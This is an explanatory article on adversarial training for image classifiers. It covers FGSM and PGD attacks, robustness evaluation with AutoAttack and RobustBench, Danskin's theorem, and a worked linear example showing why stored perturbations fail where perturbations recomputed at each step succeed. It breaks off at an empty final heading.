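# Adversarial training: why attacks are recomputed at every step and why fixed perturbations fail

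## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

A machine-learning model trained in the ordinary way can classify photographs very accurately and still fail on nearly all of them once an attacker has changed the pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice. To make models harder to fool, adversarial training includes such altered images, with their correct labels, in the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts it among the most promising defences against this kind of attack, along with certified techniques and formal verification.

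Developers can compute the altered images once, against a finished model, then store them and train on them like any other data. Or they can recompute the images throughout training, against the current model. Reusing stored images takes much less computation, and the main question is whether it works well enough. Most of the research uses image classifiers, and the basic terms are easiest to explain with them.

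### Weights, loss and two kinds of gradient

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, which are written together as θ. A neural network classifier takes an image x, a list of pixel values, and outputs a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. It is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Cross-entropy is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.7 when it is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

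A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, giving how fast the loss changes as that number rises. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. It holds the image fixed and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇_θ L(θ, x, y)

Here η is a small step size. An attacker uses the same loss but holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y). For each pixel, this gradient gives the direction of change that would raise the loss and how steeply the loss would rise. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a network, can compute the gradient with respect to either the weights or the input.

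The attacker's gradient also depends on the weights θ of the network under attack, so the most damaging perturbation to an image generally changes when the weights change.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Such attacks on linear spam filters date from 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would move an image into a wrong class of their choosing, and they found one for every image on every network they tried. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, an average distortion of about 0.06 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) reduced two small networks to zero accuracy on their training images. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in either network.

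*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, to explain why a small directed change can have a much larger effect than a bigger random one. Suppose an attacker may change each of n pixel values by at most ε. If the attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε, every change raises the score. The total increase is εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

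A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If an attacker changes each value by ε = 8/255, or about 0.03, and matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, a linear model's score shifts by about 96 times the average weight size. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift is less than twice the weight size. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave linearly enough for small directed changes to add up in the same way.

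### The perturbation budget

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. The most common rule limits the change to each pixel value separately, so that every entry of the perturbation δ lies between −ε and +ε. Papers often call this a bound on the ℓ∞ norm.

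Budgets are written as fractions of 255 because image files usually store each colour value as one of 256 brightness levels, from 0 to 255, so one level is 1/255 of the full range. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Some papers write the same budget as ε = 8. In *RobustBench* (2020), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues adopted 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of 32-by-32 colour photographs, and 4/255 for ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and more varied. A budget of one level was enough for Goodfellow and his co-authors to change an undefended ImageNet network's classification of a photograph.

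The budget has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, from which no classifier could recover the label.

Limiting how much each pixel can change also covers only a narrow range of real attacks. NIST describes attacks that use printed eyeglass frames against face recognition and stickers on road signs, where the change is plainly visible and confined to one place. Croce and his coauthors hold that resistance to small pixel changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Researchers still use this limit mainly because it is simple and lets them compare results.

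### Two standard attacks: FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the input gradient once and uses only its sign, moving each pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no allowed perturbation could raise it more. This condition effectively holds for a linear classifier, and one that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% misclassified 99% of the perturbed images at ε = 0.25. In a deep network the loss surface curves, so the gradient at the original image can poorly predict the loss after the full step.

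Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with the curvature by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The attacker starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget ε around it. Each round computes the gradient at the current altered image xₜ and moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range. In their CIFAR-10 training, Mądry and his co-authors used seven steps of two brightness levels each, with a budget of eight levels. Seven such steps could move a pixel fourteen levels from where it started, so projection is needed to keep it within the budget.

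### Why a robustness score is only an upper bound

Papers on defences usually report both clean accuracy and robust accuracy, as Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench*. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack alters them.

An image should count towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers cannot test them all, because at 8/255 most pixel values have 17 permitted levels and a CIFAR image has 3,072 values. Exact methods that avoid testing every perturbation do not scale to large networks. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly, but the attack may have missed a perturbation that causes an error. The measured figure is therefore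 an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A stronger attack may lower it, and if researchers keep the worst result for each image, further attacks cannot raise it.

The table shows the accuracy that Mądry and his co-authors reported for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with the same weights in every row.

| Attack (budget 8/255) | Network the attack was computed on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
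| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| FGSM | A separately trained copy | 67.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | A copy trained on ordinary images | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on ordinary images | 86.0% |

Testing this network with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Robust accuracy depends on the attack and the perturbation budget, so a figure reported without them means very little.

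The model used to compute an attack matters as much as the choice of attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation with full knowledge of the target model's weights. NIST explains that this assumption, which is generous to the attacker, is used to test against the worst case. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another. Transfer works to some extent even between networks with different designs, but how well it works varies widely. In the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and his co-authors, images built to defeat one small network fooled a second in 20.3% of cases, while images built for the second fooled the first in only 6.6%.

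Other methods bound robust accuracy from below by proving that no perturbation within the budget can succeed. These certified figures are often far lower than the measured ones, especially for networks not trained with certification in mind, although the two can be close. One small network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

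### AutoAttack and RobustBench

For several years, researchers tested their own defences with attacks they had chosen and tuned, and outsiders then broke many of those defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a checklist from 2019, recommends simple tests for catching bad evaluations. Attacks with many steps should beat attacks with one, and a larger perturbation budget should always raise the attacker's success rate. If either test fails, the problem is probably in the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also advises evaluators not to artificially limit the attacker's computation, because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has not made the model any more robust.

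Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to remove the need for evaluators to tune attacks by hand. They found that ordinary PGD can fail because its step size is fixed, and a bad choice leaves it stuck. The cross-entropy loss also goes flat when a network is extremely confident, so the computed gradient becomes zero. One defended network kept 79.67% accuracy under an improved PGD with cross-entropy, but only 41.16% when the attack used a loss that ignores the overall scale of the network's scores. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker while harmful perturbations still exist.

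AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other the scale-free loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so a flat loss surface does not stop it the way it can stop gradient-based attacks.

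Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random component. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for 48 of them, and more than ten points lower for 13. One defence fell from 31.4% to zero. The publicly released network by Mądry and his co-authors lost only three points, falling from 47.04% to 44.04%. The most robust models in the comparison were trained with variations of the same kind of adversarial training.

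RobustBench is a public leaderboard whose maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted models themselves. They exclude models with a random component, models whose input gradients are generally zero, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction, because no standard attack reliably measures their robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms that AutoAttack and RobustBench are still the usual ways to measure robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ordinarily trained network scores 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top RobustBench entry, an adversarially trained network from 2024, scores 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust.

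AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved. MeanSparse, a modification of that top network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel names it the most robust model on that basis. An attack adapted to the modification lowers its score to 73.10%, which puts it in second place. Another entry dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators added perturbations transferred from the network it was built on. White-box attacks are normally stronger than transferred ones, so a result like this suggests that the white-box attacks were not working properly.

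### Stored or recomputed

A developer can attack a frozen model once over the training set and store the resulting fixed perturbations, or compute fresh perturbations during training by attacking the current weights for each batch of images. With seven-step PGD, computing fresh perturbations means that every weight update takes eight gradient computations instead of one, so stored perturbations would save a lot of computation if they worked.

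The earliest experiments already updated their adversarial examples during training. Szegedy et al. mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training data and kept replacing part of that pool with new ones. Goodfellow et al. recomputed theirs against the current version of the model.

The results for transferred attacks suggest that training on stored perturbations may cause problems. A stored perturbation starts as a white-box attack on the model it was computed on, but after training changes the weights, it is in effect a transferred attack from an older model. In the table above, seven-step PGD left 50.0% accuracy when computed on the network itself and 64.2% when computed on a separately trained copy. Perturbations from an ordinarily trained copy had almost no effect. A network could similarly do well on its stored training attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones computed against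 its final weights. The comparison is imperfect because an earlier version of a network is more similar to it than a separately trained copy is, so the earlier version's perturbations may remain more effective. Only experiments on training itself can determine how quickly they lose their effect.

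## The training loop and the theory behind it

### From a pool of examples to a min-max objective

When Szegedy and colleagues first trained on adversarial examples in 2013, they wanted better accuracy on ordinary images. They used a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units and mixed a continually refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data. Test error was below 1.2%. A network of the same size had 1.6% with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They likened the method to hard-negative mining, an older computer vision practice of finding the examples a model gets wrong and emphasizing them in training. The gain appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers, with a separate pool for each layer. The gain was in ordinary test error, so it left open whether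 the network had become harder to attack.

Every example in that pool came from a slow search. FGSM needs only one gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues could compute a new perturbation for every image at every update. Their training loss gave equal weight to the clean image and the perturbed one:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)), y)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested adversarial training on MNIST with ε = 0.25. The network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. The paper also tested training on random noise, to check whether any perturbation of that size would work. Error on FGSM images was 86.2% after training with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and 90.4% after training with each pixel's change drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Because random changes mostly cancel, a noisy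 image is often no harder to classify than a clean one, and the network learns little from it.

The 17.9% error rate probably understates the network's vulnerability. All of these tests used FGSM, a one-step attack, and perturbations computed on the original, undefended network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one. Since these transferred perturbations caused slightly more errors than the white-box attack, the white-box attack probably missed perturbations that would have worked.

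Mądry and colleagues put the method on a more general footing in 2017 by writing down what the training should achieve before choosing an attack:

min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of perturbations within the budget, and E is the average over images and their labels. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that most raises the loss on a single image. In the outer minimisation, the developer looks for weights that keep the average of those worst losses low. Objectives of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on them from the late 1930s.

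The formula is appealing because a low value guarantees protection against every attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. If the worst cross-entropy loss for an image is below 0.69, the network gives the correct label a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so it classifies every perturbed version of the image correctly. However, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network.

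### The algorithm and its cost

In practice, developers approximate the inner maximum with PGD and alternate between attacking the model and updating its weights. With K attack steps of size α and a learning rate η, the loop runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training images x with their labels y.
2. For each image, pick a random starting perturbation δ with every entry between −ε and ε.
3. Keep the weights fixed and repeat K times: δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y)) ), where Π is PGD's projection step.
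4. Keep δ fixed and update the weights once: θ ← θ − η ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y), averaged over the batch.
5. Discard δ and return to line 1.

Unlike the 2014 version, this loop trains only on perturbed images. The random start in line 2 adds almost no computation and varies the attack each time the loop returns to the same image. For that reason, Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times per batch.

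Most of the computation happens in line 3. Each attack step needs one gradient pass (one run forward and one run back through the network), and the weight update needs another. With K attack steps, an update therefore takes K + 1 passes, compared with one in ordinary training. For the 40 steps used for MNIST, that is 41 passes per update.

Storing perturbations would remove nearly all of this extra computation. Suppose training goes through the dataset 100 times with K = 7. Training with fresh perturbations takes 800 gradient passes per image. If the developer attacks each image once and reuses the result, it takes 107, seven for the attack and 100 for the weight updates.

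### Danskin's theorem

Line 4 is meant to lower the worst-case loss, but it is not obvious that it does. It follows the gradient of the loss at one particular perturbation and treats that perturbation as a constant, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights and may change as soon as they do. The usual justification is a theorem that the mathematician John Danskin published in the 1960s.

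Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one image under the perturbation δ, and φ(θ) for the worst-case loss, the maximum of g(θ, δ) over all δ in S. Assume that S is closed and bounded, and that g has a gradient in θ that varies continuously with both θ and δ. Let S*(θ) be the set of perturbations that attain the maximum at the weights θ. Then the slope of φ, as the weights move in a direction h, is

φ′(θ; h) = max_{δ ∈ S*(θ)} h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ)

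If only one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, this simplifies to ∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*). The gradient of the worst-case loss is then the gradient that line 4 computes, and a small enough step against it lowers the worst-case loss.

A small change in the weights affects the worst-case loss φ in two ways. It changes the loss at the current worst perturbation, δ*, and it may shift the worst perturbation slightly. Because δ* already gives the highest loss available to the attacker, a slight shift away from it adds almost nothing. To first order, the change in φ is therefore just the change in the loss at δ*.

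Goodfellow and colleagues were concerned that gradient descent on their loss could not account for how the attacker would respond to new weights, since the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere. They tried other perturbations that the gradient could pass through, but these worked less well. Danskin's theorem shows that ignoring the attacker's response does no harm to first order, provided the attack has found the unique global maximum.

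### Why an old perturbation carries no such promise

The theorem applies to a perturbation that is worst for the current weights. If a perturbation δ_old was worst for earlier weights, we know only that g(θ, δ_old) ≤ φ(θ). Training on δ_old lowers this lower bound on the worst-case loss φ(θ), but may not lower the worst-case loss itself.

A model with a single weight θ shows how the loss on a stored perturbation can keep falling while the worst-case loss rises. Suppose the loss is θδ, with δ anywhere between −1 and 1. The attacker's best choice is δ = 1 when θ is positive and δ = −1 when θ is negative, so the worst-case loss is |θ| and the ideal weight is 0. Training starts at θ = 2, where the worst perturbation is δ = 1, and reuses that perturbation at every update with a learning rate of 0.5. The gradient is always 1, so each update lowers θ by 0.5. The first four updates bring θ to 0,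 but later updates keep lowering it. After eight updates, θ is −2 and the worst-case loss is back at 2, but the loss on the stored perturbation has dropped to −2 and is still falling, so anyone watching only the training loss would think training was going well.

With fresh perturbations, the first four updates are identical. If the weight then overshoots to −0.5, the attacker switches to δ = −1, the gradient changes sign, and the next update brings the weight back to 0.

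This argument doesn't determine how quickly a stored perturbation goes out of date. In the example, it stayed good for four updates. Danskin's theorem covers one set of weights and very small steps, so developers have to find out by experiment how often to repeat the attack.

### Kinks and approximate maxima

Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. Most use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the loss has kinks where its gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that it would not matter in practice, because the kinks occur at a vanishingly small share of possible weights and training should never land exactly on one.

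The other gap is more serious because PGD finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest point within the budget. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the inner problem is solved only approximately, although the training does seem to work against the type of perturbation used in training. Mądry and his co-authors offered a partial fix by pointing out that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region around it, so the update lowers the worst-case loss within that region. This guarantee is much weaker, since a worse perturbation may exist elsewhere in the budget.

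*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves a convergence guarantee for adversarial training when every attack ends within a set tolerance of a maximum of the loss. It also provides a measure of how close an attack has come. The proof still needs assumptions about the loss, but it doesn't require attacks to reach a maximum exactly.

Whether PGD is good enough is partly an empirical question, and the best-known evidence comes from Mądry and colleagues. For a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and ran each attempt until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for a given image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the budget and nearly at right angles to one another. It seemed that the loss had many separate local maxima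 of similar value, and that an attacker who reached any of them had done about as well as possible.

From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to resist PGD would also resist other such attacks. They acknowledged that the experiment could not rule out a few isolated peaks of much higher loss, because all 100,000 attempts used the same method. AutoAttack later lowered the accuracy under attack of their released CIFAR-10 network by only three points, which supports a modest version of the conjecture.

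### When several perturbations tie

Having many peaks of equal height helps the attacker's search but complicates the theory, because the simple form of Danskin's theorem requires a single maximum. Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary meant to cover this case, which says that the gradient at any one maximiser, as long as it is not zero, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that the corollary is false, since a step against that gradient can raise the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate.

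In their proof, Mądry and his co-authors took h to be the gradient at one maximiser, showed that φ rises in the direction h, and wrongly concluded that it falls in the direction −h. That inference works for smooth functions, but a function with a kink can rise in both directions, as |θ| does at zero.

The one-weight model above is the counterexample in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a set of lecture slides by Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of zero, so all are equally good for the attacker. If the attacker picks δ = 1, the developer gets a gradient of 1, and any step against it increases |θ|.

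In that example no direction would have helped, because θ = 0 is already the best weight. With two weights, a tie can lead to a harmful step even where improvement is possible. Suppose two perturbations tie, and the loss has gradient (1, 2) at the first and (1, −2) at the second. A small step against (1, 2) lowers the loss under the first perturbation at a rate of 5 but raises it under the second at a rate of 3, so the worst-case loss goes up. A step in the direction (−1, 0) would have lowered both losses. Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses the gradients at several maximisers to look for a step that lowers the loss at all of them.

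Cevher reports that perturbations optimised from different starting points stay well apart while reaching similar losses, much as in the 2017 experiment. Exact ties may still be rare in real training, but each update has a finite size, so a perturbation with a slightly lower loss before the update can easily have the higher loss afterwards.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early on with DDi than with PGD training, and training was more stable. But ordinary PGD training still did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common rescaling of each layer's values, and Latorre and his co-authors say that current theory cannot explain why.

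On text, the gains look largely illusory. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that, under one word-substitution attack, a film-review classifier's accuracy rose from 17.8% with ordinary training to 56.5% with DDi. However, the DDi model was so overconfident that its probabilities barely moved when the attacker changed a word, so the search for effective substitutions had little to guide it. When the researchers rescaled the model's scores during the search and then tried the resulting texts on the unmodified DDi model, its accuracy was 18.4%. A version of PGD training in the same comparison lost its apparent advantage in much the same way.

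So the objection invalidates a proof that people had relied on, but it has not yet led to a better method for the usual networks. It also gives no reason to use stored perturbations. If one current maximiser provides too little information, the natural response is to compute more fresh perturbations at each update.

### What the attacker should maximise

Another criticism concerns the loss. The developer cares about classification errors, but uses cross-entropy because the error count changes in whole-number jumps and has no useful gradient. This substitution is sound for the weight update because cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so driving it down drives down the error. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) point out that it fails for the attacker, who is trying to increase the error, because raising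 an upper bound does not guarantee that the error rises.

In a numerical version of their example, there are ten classes, the first class is correct, and an attacker can produce either of two outputs.

| | Probability of correct class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | Correct |
| Output B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Wrong |

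An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses output A and reports that the attack failed, although a successful perturbation was available.

Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker maximise the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. The attacker does this separately for every wrong class and keeps the largest result. If that result is positive, the perturbation causes an error, and if the true maximum is not positive, no allowed perturbation can. The developer still minimises cross-entropy, so the two sides have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum, as one side's gain is no longer exactly the other's loss.

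On CIFAR-10 they report robustness comparable to standard adversarial training. They also saw no robust overfitting, the common pattern in which robust accuracy starts to fall on test images while it keeps rising on training images. They take this as a sign that giving the attacker the wrong objective causes robust overfitting, which seems a large conclusion from one dataset.

The method also requires more computation. With ten classes and ten attack steps, each update needs 91 gradient passes, compared with 11 in standard adversarial training, and the number grows with the number of classes. The criticism changes what the attacker computes in line 3 of the loop, but the attacker must still recompute it at every step.

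### What recent work proves about convergence

Even if every update pointed the right way, the loop might converge slowly or not at all. Proofs from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern models much simpler than the networks people train, but they show where adversarial training differs from ordinary training.

The most detailed results come from *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026), which studies logistic regression, a linear classifier for which the attacker's problem has an exact solution. The paper assumes that some linear classifier can separate the data even after the worst perturbations. Earlier proofs needed learning rates far smaller than those used in practice, but Feng and Paudice show that the loop works with any constant learning rate. On a given dataset, the worst-case loss after t updates falls roughly as 1/t, and the weights turn towards the direction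 that leaves the widest margin around the perturbed data.

They turn very slowly. The remaining error in direction shrinks like ln ln t / ln t, where t is the number of updates, and Feng and Paudice give a two-point dataset on which it shrinks no faster. That ratio is about 0.28 after a thousand updates and 0.19 after a million.

The speed of convergence also has no guarantee that holds for all datasets. For any number of updates T above a certain minimum, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the worst-case loss after T updates is still above a fixed level, whatever the learning rate. If training continues, the loss goes up again infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression on separable data it eventually falls at every update.

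The cause is the kink from the one-weight model, which now occurs in many weights. For a linear classifier, the attack adds a term to the loss that grows with the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The constructed dataset has one strong feature and a huge number of features so faint that the attacker can reverse them. The weights on the faint features keep jumping back and forth across zero, and together these jumps outweigh the progress on the strong feature. The fact that training never lands exactly on a kink is therefore less reassuring, because the trouble comes from jumping over it. However, the construction is so extreme that it is little evidence about typical data. With a budget of 1, it needs about 286 million features to stall training for just 65 updates.

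Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, reaches a compatible result for linear regression. He limits the overall length of the perturbation and uses each data point once in training. In ordinary regression without noise in the data, a suitable constant learning rate brings the weights steadily closer to the best solution, but no constant rate guarantees this in adversarial training. Sabelli also states the tie condition more exactly than most: the worst-case loss lacks a gradient only when tied perturbations give different gradients. His analysis follows training until this first happens.

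The proofs for non-linear networks cover narrower cases. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) includes a proof that attacks which optimise the input converge, but only for very wide networks with fixed random weights. In the adversarial training loop, the attacks target weights that training has already changed. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient descent, without any attacks, approaches a robust solution in a small network with two training points, but provably slowly.

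Feng and Paudice also trained four real network architectures on CIFAR-10, using the whole dataset for each update. They tracked sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss as the weights change. In ordinary training, sharpness typically climbs to 2/η and stays near that value. In adversarial training, it climbed and then drifted downwards. To test whether this happened simply because the images changed at every update, they gave the images small random perturbations instead, and the ordinary pattern returned. Only perturbations aimed at the current weights changed the course of training, which is consistent with the noise controls of 2014.

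### The 2017 results

There was no proof for full-sized networks, so the case for the loop rested on experiments. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on freshly attacked training images fell steadily throughout training, so the updates were making progress on the min-max objective, at least as measured by PGD.

Mądry and colleagues next found that robustness takes a larger network. On MNIST they began with a tiny network and kept doubling its size. The smallest versions could learn to classify ordinary digits, but when trained against PGD they assigned every image to the same class. The researchers explain that a simple boundary may separate the images themselves, but a robust classifier has to separate the whole box of allowed perturbations around each image, which can take a much more complicated boundary. On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard network with one whose layers were ten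 times wider.

| CIFAR-10 network | Trained on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary images | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Standard | Fresh PGD images | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Ten times wider | Ordinary images | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Ten times wider | Fresh PGD images | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Extra width did little for networks trained on ordinary images. It added eight points of clean accuracy to the adversarially trained networks, but only two points of robust accuracy. The last row's 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy became the reference point for later work, though both are well below today's best scores. Mądry and colleagues knew of no earlier network that was as robust to such a range of attacks, but they called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory".

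Results were much better on MNIST. With a budget of 0.3, the trained network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 93.2% under 40-step PGD. It still scored 89.3% when the attacker took 100 steps and had 20 attempts at each image. This is probably partly because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. Mądry and his co-authors found that the network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and that each of the three had become a simple threshold. A threshold removes small changes to dark pixels, but it would help much less with colour photographs. When the researchers built such features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the resulting models on every test image.

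## A worked example: one linear classifier trained on fixed and on fresh perturbations

Mądry and colleagues recomputed their perturbations at every update, so their results don't show how much worse training on stored perturbations would have worked. For a linear classifier on normally distributed data, we can make this comparison by hand because the worst perturbation and the resulting accuracy both have short formulas. Theorists still use such models for harder questions, as in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026).

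### The data and the attack

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and 26 features. One strong feature equals y plus noise, and each of the other 25, weak features equals 0.2y plus noise. The noise is independent across features and is normally distributed with standard deviation 1.

The sign of the strong feature matches the label 84.1% of the time, and the sign of any one weak feature only 57.9% of the time. But noise partly cancels in a sum, so the sign of the sum of all 25 weak features also matches the label 84.1% of the time. A classifier trained for high accuracy should therefore use both kinds of feature.

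The attacker may shift each feature by up to ε = 0.5, which is half the strong feature's mean but 2.5 times a weak feature's mean.

A linear classifier computes the weighted sum w·x and predicts its sign, so it is right when y(w·x) is positive. The list of means, μ, is 1 followed by twenty-five values of 0.2. On clean data, y(w·x) is normally distributed with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

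As with any linear classifier, the worst attack shifts every feature by the full budget, in a direction set by the sign of its weight:

δ = −yε · sign(w)

This lowers y(w·x) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Hence

robust accuracy = Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂ )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Setting ε to 0 gives clean accuracy. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, prove a general version that also covers correlated noise and other kinds of budget.

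### Three classifiers

Without a defense, ordinary training on unlimited data finds the most accurate weights, which are proportional to the means because all features are equally noisy. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no prediction, so we can give the strong feature weight 1 and each weak feature weight 0.2. Then w·μ = 1 + 25 × 0.04 = 2 and ‖w‖₂ = √2, which gives a clean accuracy of Φ(1.41) = 92.1%. The absolute weights add up to 6, so the attack subtracts 3, and robust accuracy is Φ(−0.71) = 24.0%.

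The developer attacks the undefended model once, stores the altered examples with their correct labels, and trains a new model on them alone. The undefended model's weights are all positive, so the attack lowers every feature by 0.5 when the label is +1 and raises it by 0.5 when the label is −1. In the stored data, the strong feature has mean 0.5 times the label, and each weak feature has mean −0.3 times the label. The attack doesn't change the noise, so the best weights are again the means, 0.5 and −0.3.

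This model scores Φ(1.58) = 94.3% on the stored examples. On clean data, however, w·μ = 0.5 − 25 × 0.06 = −1, so accuracy is only 26.4%, well below the 50% expected by chance. A fresh attack lowers w·μ by another 4, which reduces accuracy to 0.08%.

The classifier with the highest robust accuracy ignores the weak features. Under attack, a positive weight on a weak feature adds 0.2 times the weight to the numerator of the formula but subtracts 0.5 times the weight, so the numerator falls. With a negative weight, both terms lower it. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) proves the same result for a similar Gaussian model. With the strong feature alone, clean accuracy is Φ(1) = 84.1% and robust accuracy is Φ(0.5) = 69.1%.

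| Model | Strong weight | Each weak weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1 | 0.2 | 92.1% | 24.0% |
| Retrained on stored perturbations | 0.5 | −0.3 | 26.4% | 0.08% |
| Robust optimum | 1 | 0 | 84.1% | 69.1% |

No other classifier, linear or not, does better than 69.1% under attack. Suppose the attacker shifts the strong feature by 0.5 and each weak feature by exactly 0.2, always against the label. The weak features are then pure noise, and the strong feature has mean 0.5 times the label, so no classifier can recover the label more than 69.1% of the time. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives a proof for Gaussian classes in general.

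### Why the stored perturbations fail

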